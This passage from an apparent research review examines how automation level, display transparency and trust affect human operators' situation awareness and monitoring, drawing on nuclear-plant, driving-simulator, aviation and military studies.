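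A Halden study from 1998 ran into the same difficulty. Two process experts and a nuclear engineer had classified six realistic scenarios by how automated they were. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to check the classification against records of what the plant's automatic devices had done. One of their indexes added up the activity of the automatic devices and subtracted the work that operators had done by hand:

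index = Σ(automatic activity) − Σ(manual replacements)

Other indexes measured how long the devices were active, or left out the manual work. The indexes disagreed with each other, and none matched the experts' judgement. The researchers could get almost any ranking of the six scenarios, depending on what they chose to count.

This is a good reason to be careful when comparing whole plants or whole jobs. It matters less for the experiment with the stuck valve, where the researchers varied the automation of one procedure system and could say which version was more automated. If the degree of automation means little in complex work, designers also can't learn much from favourable findings that awareness rises with it.

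### Automated procedures in other simulators

Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory found a loss of awareness that the Halden experiment did not. *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation* (Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues, 2015) describes two experiments with an imaginary chemical plant, simple enough for psychology students to run after a little training. In the first, 101 students worked at one of four levels of automation, from manual to fully automatic, and their awareness did not differ between levels. The researchers suspected that the students were too overwhelmed to develop much awareness at any level.

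After the researchers revised the simulator, the second experiment showed the classic trade-off, in which more automation improved results in normal operation but worsened awareness and performance when there was a fault. One of the middle levels let people choose which of four tasks to hand over to the computer. Results in normal operation were closer to those of full automation than with a fixed intermediate level, but people were no better at dealing with faults.

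The Halden and Idaho experiments differed in too many ways to show whether expertise protected the Halden crews. Unlike those crews, the Idaho participants had to cope with failures of the automation itself, and the plants, tasks and measures of awareness also differed. To isolate the effect of expertise, researchers would have to give professionals and novices the same plant and the same failures.

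*Effects of Automation for Emergency Operating Procedures on Human Performance* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2021) compared paper, electronic and computer-based procedures for nuclear emergencies. With the most automated version, participants performed well and had a lower mental workload, but they also had lower awareness. Moving from paper to a computer changes both what operators see and what the machine does for them, so either change could explain the lower awareness.

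In a simulated planetary habitat, people who supervised an automated procedure seemed as aware of the situation as people who carried it out themselves. In *Effect of Automating Procedural Work on Situation Awareness and Workload*, Schreckenghost, Holden and colleagues (2023) had 27 participants carry out procedures by hand, share the steps with the automation, or supervise while it did them. The speed and accuracy of their answers to a version of SPAM's timed questions did not differ significantly between the three arrangements. Participants rated their workload highest when working by hand and lowest when supervising.

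Air traffic controllers who only watched had answered the same kind of questions more slowly. A procedure may be easier to follow than traffic because its steps come in a known order. But the habitat study, with 27 people, could also have been too small to detect a modest loss. Although supervising was the least work, 56 percent of participants preferred to share the steps with the automation.

All of these experiments include a condition in which people do the work themselves or share it. *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant* (Schreck, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) came closer to comparing two forms of supervision. Students working alone supervised a computer as it carried out a nuclear emergency procedure. The computer either waited for approval before acting (management by consent) or went ahead unless the student stopped it (management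 by exception, the more autonomous arrangement).

Operators responded about a fifth faster to a secondary task with the more autonomous system, which suggests that they had attention to spare. But their ratings of time pressure rose from 19 to 28 out of 100, and their heart rate and workload ratings during the task suggested more effort. Their ratings of overall workload after the task did not differ significantly between the systems.

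One likely reason is that a system that waits for approval lets the supervisor set the pace, for example by taking longer to check a valve. When the system proceeds by itself, the supervisor no longer has to approve each step, but has to understand it and object before it is too late. Schreck and colleagues measured workload and trust but not awareness, so we don't know whether the students used their spare attention to follow the plant or failed to keep up with the computer.

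## Studies of automated driving

With partial automation, a car steers and controls its own speed, but the driver must keep watching the road and take over whenever the car can't handle a situation. At higher levels of automation, the driver may look away because the car must give a timely warning before the driver has to take over.

The best-known review of this research, *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (De Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014), compared driving by hand with two kinds of automation. Adaptive cruise control keeps a set distance from the car ahead while the driver steers. The review used "highly automated driving" for any system that controlled both speed and steering, whether or not the driver still had to watch. Nearly all the studies it pooled took place in simulators, because cars with such systems were only just reaching the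 market.

### What drivers do with spare attention

De Winter and colleagues pooled 37 studies with 1,049 participants, but only to measure workload.

| | By hand | Cruise control | Speed and steering automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated workload (0–100) | 43.5 | 38.6 | 22.7 |
| Tasks completed on an in-car display | 100% | 112% | 261% |

The big change comes when the car takes over the steering. A person who steers has to look at the road and correct the car's course at least every three seconds, which leaves little time for anything else. So the table mainly shows the effect of going from steering to watching, not the effect of adding autonomy when people are already only watching.

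The researchers found too few comparable studies of situation awareness to pool, so they reviewed them one by one. They concluded that automation can make drivers more aware than driving by hand does if they are motivated or told to look for objects, but that it makes them less aware when they turn to other tasks.

For cars that also steer, the studies that tested this directly were small. Davis and colleagues had 12 people ride in an automated military convoy and spot as many barrels, cones and trash cans as they could. They found 47 percent, compared with 39 percent when they drove themselves. McDowell and colleagues ran a similar test with 11 people, who looked for green silhouettes beside the road. They measured sensitivity, which takes false alarms into account:

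d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Sensitivity is z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of targets a person reports, F is the share of non-targets they report by mistake, and z converts each share to a position on the normal curve. Sensitivity was 2.10 with automation and 1.85 without. If people wrongly reported 5 percent of non-targets, they would find 68 percent of targets with automation and 58 percent without.

Barnard and Lai found the opposite in a simulator study in which six people did visual tasks such as watching a video or reading a map. With automation, they noticed 63 percent of the sheep and police cars that appeared beside the road, compared with 77 percent when they were driving. While the video played, they looked at the centre of the road 40 percent of the time with automation and 62 percent without it. Steering seems to have limited how much attention people gave the video.

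None of the three studies varied only motivation, so the contrast could have other causes. Motivation is still a plausible explanation, because automation gives drivers spare attention and their goals determine where it goes.

The attention that automation frees may not go to anything that matters for safety. In *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* (Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi, 2024), 27 people drove a simulated highway for ten minutes by hand and ten minutes with partial automation, passing ten billboards on each drive. In a surprise memory test afterwards, they recognised an average of 6.0 billboards from the automated drive and 4.4 from the manual one. With automation, they looked at more billboards and remembered a larger share of those they looked at. The time they spent looking at the road and mirrors fell from 65 percent in the manual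 drive to 42 percent in the automated one.

If the researchers had treated the billboard questions as a test of situation awareness, they would have concluded that automation improved it. The convoy studies have a similar weakness, because a driver who spots more cones beside the road may not notice any sooner that the vehicle is drifting out of its lane.

The instructions also differed, which may matter. The convoy drivers had to press a button and call out each target, so the experimenters could see whether they were looking. Jalal Eddine and colleagues only told people to stay attentive. General instructions like that seem to have little effect. In a Japanese test-track study that de Winter and colleagues describe, eight of 30 people fell asleep even though researchers had told them that the automated steering might fail and that they would then have to take over.

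### Forty minutes of looking for hazards

Giving drivers a specific task doesn't keep them alert indefinitely. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, asked people in a simulated automated car to watch for hazards for 40 minutes. Their reactions slowed and they detected far fewer hazards as the drive went on. The drop in detection from beginning to end was 30 percent, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018). In a follow-up experiment, drivers' ability to react to hazards fell by as much as 21 percent, as Auto Dealer Today's *Study: Danger of Driverless Vehicles Grows With Time* (2019) reported.

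These drivers had been asked to do what de Winter and colleagues thought would produce good awareness. The two findings are compatible, since an average over a whole drive can be higher with automation even if performance falls over its course. But a designer who relies on motivated drivers should expect their performance to get worse as the drive goes on.

The 2018 experiment followed people in one kind of car, so it can't show how much of the decline was due to automation. Greenlee and colleagues later compared automated with manual driving. Participants pressed a button when a stopped vehicle blocked their lane and ignored vehicles that had stopped safely. Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) report in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* that the two groups did not differ significantly overall. However, drivers with automation got worse at telling dangerous vehicles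 from harmless ones as the drive went on, and they raised more false alarms. According to Jalal Eddine and colleagues, manual drivers showed no such change.

The increase in false alarms suggests that the decline occurred partly because Greenlee's drivers became less able to judge what they saw. A growing reluctance to report doubtful signals, which some researchers believe causes much of the vigilance decrement, should have reduced false alarms.

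The participants in the 2018 experiment also found monitoring demanding and stressful. This seems to contradict the low workload in the pooled studies, possibly because many of those studies didn't require drivers to watch as closely. In one, drivers who had nothing else to do rated their workload at only 11 out of 100. Automated driving may be more tiring for people who monitor properly than for those who let their attention drift, which would give conscientious drivers an incentive to stop monitoring.

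It is unclear how well such results apply to ordinary driving. Cabrall and colleagues (2016) found little overlap between the classic vigilance decrement and the tasks researchers use to study driver vigilance. They also found major differences in instructions and conditions between simulator and road experiments.

Some evidence comes from real roads. In *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues (2024) had people do a detection task while driving four cars with partial automation, including a Tesla Model 3. According to the report of the billboard study, which Biondi also worked on, performance on this task declined faster with partial automation than in manual driving. Like the simulator comparison, this compares watching with acting.

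### Seeing the hazard and failing to act

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), a study by researchers at Volvo Cars, tested whether keeping drivers' eyes on the road would solve the problem. In three test-track experiments, 106 drivers supervised a car that drove itself very reliably for half an hour. Then the vehicle in front moved out of the lane and revealed either a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the automation did not avoid.

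Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. The researchers had also explained the system's limits and told drivers they were responsible for supervising it. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28 percent) crashed into the object while looking at it.

Victor and colleagues think these drivers did not understand that they needed to act. They had seen the object but apparently expected the car to deal with it, which in terms of situation awareness is an error of prediction rather than perception. Judged by eye tracking alone, they would have seemed good supervisors, and a model of missed failures based on where people look would not have predicted their crashes.

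The 28 percent figure combines collisions with a parked car and collisions with a garbage bag, which a driver might reasonably choose to run over. Everyone also drove a highly reliable car, so the study can't show whether drivers of a less reliable one would have intervened sooner. That comparison would test Endsley's conundrum directly.

A 2026 study by Lee and colleagues also found that how well drivers saw hazards did not match how well they responded to them. The study tested 48 regular drivers in a large moving simulator at the University of Leeds. Each person completed four nine-minute drives through a town, driving manually and with hands-off partial automation, each in daylight and after dark. In each drive, a pedestrian or a car entered their path three times and stopped short of it three times. The researchers expected automation to help people see hazards sooner because they no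 longer had to steer.

In five of the six types of event, drivers first looked at the hazard about equally early with and without automation. The exception was a pedestrian who approached from the left and stopped at the roadside, whom drivers saw after an average of 1.58 seconds with automation and 2.07 seconds without. But drivers reacted later with automation in all three events that required a reaction.

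| Average first reaction | By hand | Hands-off automation |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses from the left | 0.58 s before the hazard developed | 0.39 s after |
| Pedestrian crosses from the right | 0.02 s after | 0.66 s after |
| Oncoming car turns across the road | 1.64 s before | 0.59 s before |

The car was travelling at 30 miles per hour, so it covered between 9 and 14 metres during these delays. Manual drivers often slowed down or steered away before the danger developed, while drivers with automation tended to wait until it had.

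Part of the difference may come from the measurement. The researchers counted any turn of the steering wheel by more than two degrees as a reaction, and people driving manually turn the wheel anyway. A driver with hands off the wheel also needs time to reach it. Or drivers may wait because taking over is a nuisance if the pedestrian then stops. Any of these could produce a difference even if the drivers were equally aware.

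Still, the drivers rarely failed to respond. For each of the three hazards, the researchers had usable reactions from at least 184 of 192 planned encounters. Hazards came about once a minute, and the researchers had told drivers the car couldn't detect any of them. In the Volvo experiments, by contrast, drivers had half an hour of evidence that the car could drive safely without their help. The two studies differ in many other ways, but together suggest that people intervene more readily when they are sure the car won't.

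Two further experiments fit this interpretation. In *Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving*, Glaser, Llaneras and colleagues (2016) gave people visual tasks of different lengths and then showed them a road scene. How long they had looked away did not affect how often or how quickly they detected an imminent hazard. But they only had to press a button when they saw one, not judge whether the car would handle it.

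In *The effects of driving with different levels of unreliable automation* (de Winter, Stanton and colleagues, 2016), people responded quickly to a stop sign, a crossing pedestrian or a braking car, but often failed to react when the automation failed while their car was moving slowly. Such a failure may attract less attention than an obvious hazard, especially at a speed where little seems to change.

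### Does more automation make drivers slower to step in?

Some of the experiments in the 2014 review compared cruise control with a system that also steered. In one by Strand and colleagues, the automation failed without warning as the car ahead braked hard. Drivers whose car had also been steering reacted too late to avoid a collision in 43 percent of cases, compared with 22 percent for drivers with cruise control. In another, by Young, nearly as many people responded to a failure of the more automated system (25 of 44) as to a failure of cruise control (27 of 44).

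These results offer mixed support for the idea that monitoring gets worse as automation increases. They also don't isolate the effect of autonomy, because the drivers using cruise control were still steering and so had to keep looking at the road.

The timing of a warning can make a large difference. In a study by Flemisch and colleagues, the automation failed two seconds before a curve and sounded an alarm, and none of the five drivers kept the car on the road. Gold and colleagues warned inattentive drivers five or seven seconds before they would reach a stationary object, and the drivers avoided it. Automation that lets drivers look away depends on the car detecting its limits that far in advance. With partial automation, the driver has to step in when the car doesn't detect that it has reached a limit.

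### Experience with partial automation

Most of these experiments gave people less than an hour with an unfamiliar system, but owners use theirs for years, and their attention may change over that time. According to Jalal Eddine and colleagues, Dunn and co-workers proposed in 2019 that drivers move from a novelty phase, in which they learn what the system can do, to an experienced phase, in which they trust it more and become slower to notice failures.

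The road data fit the first half of this account, that drivers look away more when the system is on. In Morando and colleagues' 2021 study of Tesla's Autopilot, drivers looked at the road 76 percent of the time when driving manually and 64 percent with partial automation. The comparison doesn't show whether drivers using automation watch the road less as they gain experience. To test that, researchers would need to follow the same drivers from their first week with a system. Later software may also have changed drivers' habits.

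However, some findings suggest that experience can help people supervise automation. In a survey that de Winter and colleagues cite, people who had owned cruise control longer were more aware of its limits. In a simulator study, drivers who had used cruise control before reacted faster when another car cut in front of them. In Young's experiment, 16 of 44 people responded to a critical event in the first trial, and 36 did in the second.

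What drivers have seen the system do probably matters more than how long they have had it. Drivers often meet the limits of cruise control, and Young's participants had just seen the automation fail. A driver whose car has handled every situation for a year has learned that it can be left alone. More capable automation gives drivers more of that experience and fewer reminders of its limits.

### The Tempe operator

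In the fatal Uber crash of 2018, the operator looked up about one second before impact. In simulator tests by Damböck and colleagues, drivers took about 0.9 seconds from first glancing at a hazard to pressing the brake when driving by hand, and 1.5 to 1.6 seconds with automation. With either reaction time, the operator looked up too late to stop the car.

Federal investigators saw complacency in the Uber driver's distraction, and complacency increases with the level of automation, according to a commentary on the crash by Visual Expert. If so, supervisors of highly automated cars should monitor less well than the drivers in most experiments, who used partial automation. That may be right, but a single crash can't confirm it, and the Uber driver had the same job as any driver with partial automation, even though the company was developing a car to drive itself.

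Her case also shows that people can have little motivation to follow an instruction when supervisors rarely check whether they do. A system that tracked her gaze and sounded an alarm might have made her look up in time. It would not have helped the Volvo drivers who crashed, because they were already looking.

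## Experiments that change the display and keep the autonomy fixed

The Volvo drivers who hit an object in plain view apparently expected their car to avoid it. A display showing that the car hadn't registered the object might have corrected that expectation without changing how the car drove. Experiments on transparency test this idea and show how much of a gain credited to autonomy could come from a better display.

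### The usual design

Researchers take one automated system, keep its behaviour the same and vary what it shows. Many follow a scheme that Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed in 2014, modelled on Endsley's three levels of awareness. The simplest display shows the machine's current state, goals and plans. The next adds its reasons, and the fullest also adds its predictions and how uncertain they are. (Engineers who build remote-controlled robots sometimes use "transparent" in almost the opposite sense, for an interface so unobtrusive that the operator forgets the machine is there.)

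Each display contains everything in the one before, so the amount of information changes along with the kind. If people do worse with the fullest display, the predictions may have confused them, or they may have had too much to read. Showing one group the predictions without the reasons would help to separate these explanations.

### Seventeen experiments and three kinds of job

van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, screened 1,575 papers and found 17 that tested transparency experimentally in safety-critical work. All of them added information cumulatively. Nine measured situation awareness, and in each case it either improved with transparency or didn't change. Only two found an increase in workload. In one of those, people's eyes rested longer on the fuller display. In the other, the extra text apparently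 made the task feel more physically demanding.

The benefits of transparency depended on the supervisor's job. In six studies, people responded to a machine's proposals, such as plans for a group of drones. With more transparency, they tended to accept more of the correct proposals and reject more of the wrong ones. In five studies, people supervised a system and stepped in when necessary, and the results were moderately positive. In the remaining six, people only monitored, and van de Merwe and colleagues found no clear pattern. Only one of those six measured awareness, workload and performance together, and it found no effect on any of them.

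The evidence is strongest for tasks where the supervisor still has a decision to make, and weakest for passive monitoring. The review also counts results without pooling them, because the studies reported their statistics too inconsistently to combine. Sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176, and 12 of the 17 studies used people who were not experts in the task.

In a later experiment, reported in van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues' *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, 34 professional ship's navigators interpreted the output of an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. They worked through 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex, at four levels of transparency, which varied how much they saw of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

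Greater transparency increased the navigators' awareness without increasing their workload. Complex traffic generally made them less aware, but transparency cancelled this effect on their comprehension of the system's reasoning. Some of that gain is almost unavoidable, since people can answer questions about a system's reasons more easily when they can see those reasons than when they have to guess.

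The navigators also took longer to understand what the system was doing when the display included the system's reasoning. A few more seconds would have mattered in Tempe, though they may not matter on a ship with minutes to spare.

### Questions that one display can't answer

The choice of questions can create an apparent gain. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) had 45 students watch an icon of a small ground vehicle travelling with a squad of soldiers. The students couldn't intervene, so this was passive monitoring.

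One group saw only the current state of four resources, including the battery and communications. A second group also saw zones on the map that would help or hinder the vehicle, which explained why a resource had dropped. A third group also saw predicted resource levels and which zones were uncertain.

The researchers asked eight questions throughout the session. Students with the basic display couldn't have known the answers to three of them, including what hazard the vehicle had last crossed. The correct response for this group was "I don't know", which the researchers decided would be unfair to score. They left out these three questions, and a fourth for statistical reasons, when they compared all the groups.

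| Average score | Status only | Status and zones | Predictions and uncertainty added |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four questions compared | 78% | 78% | 76% |
| All eight questions | 63% | 80% | 78% |

The second row averages the published scores for all eight questions, and on that average the richer displays seem to improve awareness by at least 15 points. On the four fairer questions, the three groups score about the same. Boyce and colleagues did find an overall difference on those four (p = 0.014), but no two groups differed reliably. With only 15 students per group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

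Workload didn't differ either. On one of the three trust questionnaires, trust rose only in the group that saw status and zones. In the group with the fullest display, 12 of the 15 students named the basic status icons as useful, and nobody named the predictions. The students may not have used the predictions, which were supposed to help them.

### An agent that is wrong a third of the time

Nothing in that experiment depended on what the students understood, but in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) tested people with an agent that needed checking. The agent was a version of RoboLeader, the convoy software from their 2013 study. When the convoy approached a possible hazard, RoboLeader suggested another route, which the operator accepted or rejected. Only 66 percent of the suggestions were right. Messages from headquarters reported whether a hazard was real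 or had cleared, so operators could recognise wrong suggestions.

The researchers measured complacency mainly by the number of wrong suggestions that people accepted. In the first experiment, 60 people each worked with one of three versions of RoboLeader. The first version only recommended a change of route, the second also gave the reason, and the third added the time at which RoboLeader had received the information.

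Giving reasons made people less complacent, but adding the time encouraged complacency and led to worse performance and poorer calibration of trust. Wright and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity. An operator can check a reason such as fog on the road against the messages from headquarters. But if she learns that the report of fog is an hour old, she still doesn't know whether the fog has lifted, and if she can't find out, she may just let RoboLeader decide.

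In a second experiment, operators also received information about the alternative route. Reasons then had little effect on complacency, perhaps because operators could compare the routes themselves. The ambiguous time still seemed harmful, since operators performed worse and decided faster. Differences between individuals also mattered more than in the first experiment.

RoboLeader's suggestions were equally reliable whichever version people used, so the display alone made them more or less complacent.

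(Three recruits to the first experiment fell asleep during their sessions, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. This is normal practice, but it removes the most complete monitoring failures from the data.)

### Where the information appears

Jamieson and Skraaning, whose valve experiment found that awareness rose with more automation, also ran three transparency experiments with licensed nuclear operators. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, the displays in the first two showed the automation's activity beside the equipment it controlled, among other additions. Operators responded faster to faults, detected more of them and found the work less complex. Their self-rated awareness improved only in the second experiment, where spoken feedback explained both what had failed and why.

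These results are among the most relevant here because they come from professionals and include problem detection. They show that changing the display can improve monitoring even when autonomy stays the same.

In the third experiment, automation started up a whole plant from cold. (This may be the same start-up study that Jamieson and Skraaning later searched for signs of operators falling out of the loop.) The researchers added two separate displays that showed the automation's actions, alerts and history. Awareness and workload didn't change, but operators detected fewer deviations in the plant and carried out fewer checks. The reviewers suspect the operators struggled to monitor the plant and the automation at once, and that the new displays drew their attention. That is plausible, but the automation differed from that in the first two experiments, so the layout may not fully explain the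 results.

### The case for hiding information

*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025), from the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, reaches the most negative conclusion. In the experiment, 24 Army aviators did four tasks at once on a desktop simulator: responding to warning lights, tuning radios, keeping a target centred and balancing fuel tanks. A computer model estimated their workload from moment to moment. When the estimate was too high, the automation either took over a task or suggested that the aviator hand one over. When it was too low, the automation either gave a task back or suggested that the aviator take one back.

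In half of the sessions, an extra panel showed aviators the workload estimate and the thresholds that triggered a change. In the other half, they saw only the switches that turned automation on and off. The researchers call the first display transparent and the second opaque. They concluded that the transparent display raised workload and the opaque one gave better comprehension and projection, so they recommend opaque displays by default in demanding flight.

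Their own averages don't support all of this. The table combines the two types of handover, and higher task and awareness scores are better.

| Average | Opaque | Transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated workload (0–100) | 61.4 | 61.0 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Warning light score (0–100) | 65.2 | 67.5 |
| Comprehension score (0–100) | 77.5 | 69.5 |
| Projection score (0–100) | 28.5 | 63.0 |

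The workload claim comes from a test that combined ten measures. When the measures were tested individually, only the multitasking and warning-light scores differed reliably between the displays, and both were better with the transparent one. Self-rated workload, pupil size and heart activity showed no reliable difference. Projection was much better with the transparent display, though the researchers say that comprehension was better with the opaque one.

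The columns in the published table may be swapped. But correcting them would replace one contradiction with another, because the opaque display would then have better multitasking and projection scores but a worse comprehension score. Until Vogl and colleagues resolve this, their study is weak evidence that transparency raises workload. The transparent panel also let aviators adjust how the automation made its decisions, so it added a control as well as information.

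### Voluntary and forced handover

The same study also compared two ways of handing over a task, with more consistent results. In voluntary handover, a switch changed colour to suggest a handover, and the aviator decided whether to make it. In forced handover, the computer moved tasks back and forth without giving the aviator a choice.

Aviators scored higher with voluntary handover than with forced handover on comprehension (83.5 compared with 63.5) and on the radio task (an average of 69 compared with 44). Projection scores didn't differ reliably. Perception was a little better with forced handover (64 compared with 55.5), although the report describes voluntary handover as better for awareness overall.

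One of the comprehension questions asked which tasks the automation had recently handled. People who turn the automation on themselves should remember this more easily, which would be consistent with Bainbridge's argument about memory. This is useful to know, as the crash of the Eastern Airlines L-1011 showed. But better recall doesn't show that voluntary handover would help someone detect a fault in a task the automation was doing.

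Aviators also spent less time looking at the automated fuel task when handovers were voluntary. Vogl and colleagues interpret this as better calibrated trust. It could equally be complacency, because the researchers had set the automation to score only about 80 percent on that task, and they don't report whether aviators noticed when it did badly. With forced handover, the computer could return the task at any moment, so aviators had good reason to keep watching it.

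Forced handover raises the degree of automation as well as changing the display, because the computer decides when to take over in addition to doing the task. The comprehension result is therefore modest evidence that more autonomy reduces awareness, though it also reflects the difference between making a decision and watching a computer make it.

### Why the results differ

This is probably partly because information takes attention to read. A status mark beside a valve takes almost no extra attention from an operator who is already looking at the valve, while a separate panel requires another glance. Aviators with four tasks have little time for extra glances. Among the drone operators Mitchell and colleagues studied, those whose display predicted busy periods did worst.

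Information also seems to be more useful when it helps with a decision the supervisor is about to make. RoboLeader's reasons helped people judge a suggestion, while showing them the age of a report raised a question they couldn't answer. This may be why transparency has worked best for people responding to proposals. Someone who only monitors has no particular decision to make and may not know which of the machine's reasons to examine.

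The studies also measured awareness differently. Some asked about the machine, some asked about its surroundings, and others relied on self-ratings. One study in the 2022 review found that awareness improved when measured with SAGAT, which asks factual questions, but didn't change when measured with SART, which uses self-ratings.

For studies of autonomy, this means that a fuller display could also distract supervisors and hide a real benefit of autonomy.

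### What a study of autonomy must hold constant

The most informative design tests both levels of autonomy with both displays. Suppose it gives these results, which are invented:

| Failures detected | Basic display | Full display |
|---|---|---|
| Less autonomous system | 50% | 65% |
| More autonomous system | 52% | 70% |

A study that compared only the less autonomous system with the basic display and the more autonomous system with the full display would report a gain of 20 points. Most of that comes from the display:

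20 = (65 − 50) + (70 − 65)

The first bracket is the effect of the display on the less autonomous system, and the second is the effect of autonomy when both systems have the full display. Autonomy adds only two points with the basic display, so its benefit can depend on the display. A study that used a single display would not show this.

The displays can't always be identical. A car that only keeps its distance from the car ahead has no route to show, unlike a self-driving car. Researchers can still show the same kinds of information about what each system does, in the same place and with a similar amount to read. If one display gives reasons for the system's actions, the other should too. Training should also match, because an instructor who explains one system's limits more fully gives its supervisors extra information even when the displays are matched.

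Supervisors should also have the same controls and handover rules. Otherwise, someone who approves each change on the less autonomous system may know more about that system for that reason alone. If handover rules are part of what makes one system more autonomous, researchers should test them separately from how much of the task the machine performs.

Supervisors must be able to answer any question about awareness from either display. The experiment with the ground vehicle shows that this is easy to get wrong. Researchers should also match how often failures occur, how visible they are, and how long supervisors have to respond. If a sensor fault turns an icon red on one system and leaves no trace on the other, the comparison measures the effect of the icon.

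Testing all four combinations would take 1,560 people, because distinguishing detection rates of 50 and 60 percent requires 390 per group. Researchers who can't recruit that many could give both systems the same full display and test only two groups. They would learn whether higher autonomy improves monitoring with that display, but not how much the display itself contributes.

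## Trust, reliance and performance

Some studies find that trust and performance are more strongly correlated when a system does more of the work. But trust can affect a supervisor's performance only through what she does, such as how often she checks the machine or takes over. It therefore matters whether people who trust a system more also rely on it more, which researchers have often assumed.

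### Asking people and watching them

Most researchers measure trust by questionnaire. In the most cited one, which Jian and colleagues published in 2000, people rate 12 statements about how much they trust or distrust a particular system. According to *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), scores on a shorter, three-item scale changed when experimenters made a system more or less trustworthy. The scores also predicted whether people said they intended to rely on the system, which doesn't establish that they would actually rely on it.

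Researchers measure reliance by counting how often people accept a machine's output, tracking how much they look at the machine, or recording how long they leave it running before they intervene. All of these measures can be misleading. A driver may look away because her phone rang, or intervene late simply because she reacts slowly.

Acceptance is tricky because people often agree with a machine without relying on it. The researchers behind *Why not both?* (2023) asked participants how much they had relied on a model's advice. In 29 percent of the trials in which person and model agreed, participants said they had relied on it very little. One way around this is to record a person's estimate before and after the advice. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) describes the resulting measure, the weight of advice:

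weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who values a house at 200,000, hears 300,000 from the machine and settles on 250,000 has given the advice a weight of 0.5.

Researchers who study alarms also distinguish "compliance", responding to an alarm, from "reliance", accepting that all is well when there is no alarm. They call the two together "dependence". Here, "reliance" covers both.

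### How closely trust and reliance agree

*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both trust in automation and dependence on it. The correlation across people was "quite low", so people who trust automation more don't necessarily rely on it more.

The first chapter of Patton's (2023) dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, appears to be an earlier version of the review and gives detailed figures. The average correlation between self-reported trust and reliance was 0.15, so trust accounted for only about 2 percent (0.15 squared) of the variation in reliance. The 25 individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, but the lowest came from a sample of 18 people and the highest from a sample of just six.

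Random error in the measurements makes a correlation look weaker than it is, but probably not by enough to rescue this one. If the questionnaire and the behavioural measure each had a consistency of 0.7, where 1 means no random error, the underlying correlation would be:

0.15 / √(0.7 × 0.7) ≈ 0.21

Patton averaged the eye-tracking results separately and found a stronger correlation of −0.31, meaning that people who trusted the automation more tended to look at it less. This figure matters most for passive monitoring, but it comes from only 41 people, because two of the three correlations used the same 35 participants and the third used six.

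These correlations compare people who use the same machine, and comparing machines gives a different result. Patton and Wickens found that when experimenters made automation more reliable, both trust and reliance increased, though trust ratings rose twice as fast. A more reliable machine can therefore increase both, even if the users who trust it most are not the ones who rely on it most.

One study in Patton's table, by Chien and colleagues, compares two degrees of automation. The correlation between trust and acceptance of the system's advice was 0.30 at the lower degree and 0.09 at the higher degree. Each figure is based on 360 people, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. We would expect the opposite if trust mattered more when the system does more, although the study related trust to acceptance, not to performance.

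Trust and reliance agree much more closely when researchers measure both by asking participants. In *When To Seek Help* (2024), a study of people supervising an autonomous system, reliance ratings rose by 0.63 points for each extra point of trust. But this may be because people give similar answers to similar questions. Stated trust and behaviour diverged among gig drivers using an AI decision aid for their work in *Missing Pieces* (2024). Two redesigned versions of the aid nearly doubled reliance compared with the basic version, but trust scores did not differ significantly and, if anything, were lower for the redesigned versions.

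### Seventeen Army aviators

In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) tested the link with 17 Army aviators on the simulator their laboratory had also used to study transparent displays. The aviators did four tasks at once in four trials of about five minutes each. They could hand any task to the automation at any time, and a prompt suggested doing so when their performance slipped. The automation was 70 percent accurate in two trials and 90 percent accurate in the other two.

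Before the trials, the aviators answered questions about their general tendency to trust technology, and after each trial they rated their trust in the automation on Jian's scale. Those with a stronger tendency to trust technology reported more trust in the automation (p = 0.047). But neither measure predicted how long they left it on, whether they switched it on unprompted or whether they followed the prompts.

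How often aviators handed over a task depended on the type of task. They handed over fuel management unprompted in 59 of 68 trials and target tracking in 51, but the radio in only 25 and the warning lights in 24. They were also more likely to follow a prompt when they felt busier.

The result fits Patton's low average, but it doesn't show that trust has no influence. If we count each aviator once, a study of 17 people has an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation only if the correlation is about 0.63 or stronger. Having the same chance of detecting a correlation of 0.15 would take almost 350 people.

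The aviators used the automation about equally whether it was 70 or 90 percent accurate. This may have been sensible, even though it looks like poor calibration. Someone doing four tasks at once might be less than 70 percent accurate on each by hand, in which case both versions are worth using.

Task scores were about one point higher for each additional 10 percent of the time that the automation was on. Ranes and colleagues conclude that reliance improved performance, which is plausible because the automation was doing the tasks. But the aviators chose when to use it, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The aviators' workload ratings did not fall, and the researchers suggest that the aviators kept monitoring the automation. The researchers recorded eye movements that could test this, but did not analyse them in the report.

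### Why trust predicts so little

People may decide whether to use automation partly by comparing it with themselves. In Patton's experiments, which included managing a simulated warehouse and spotting hostile ships, participants used automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their self-confidence.

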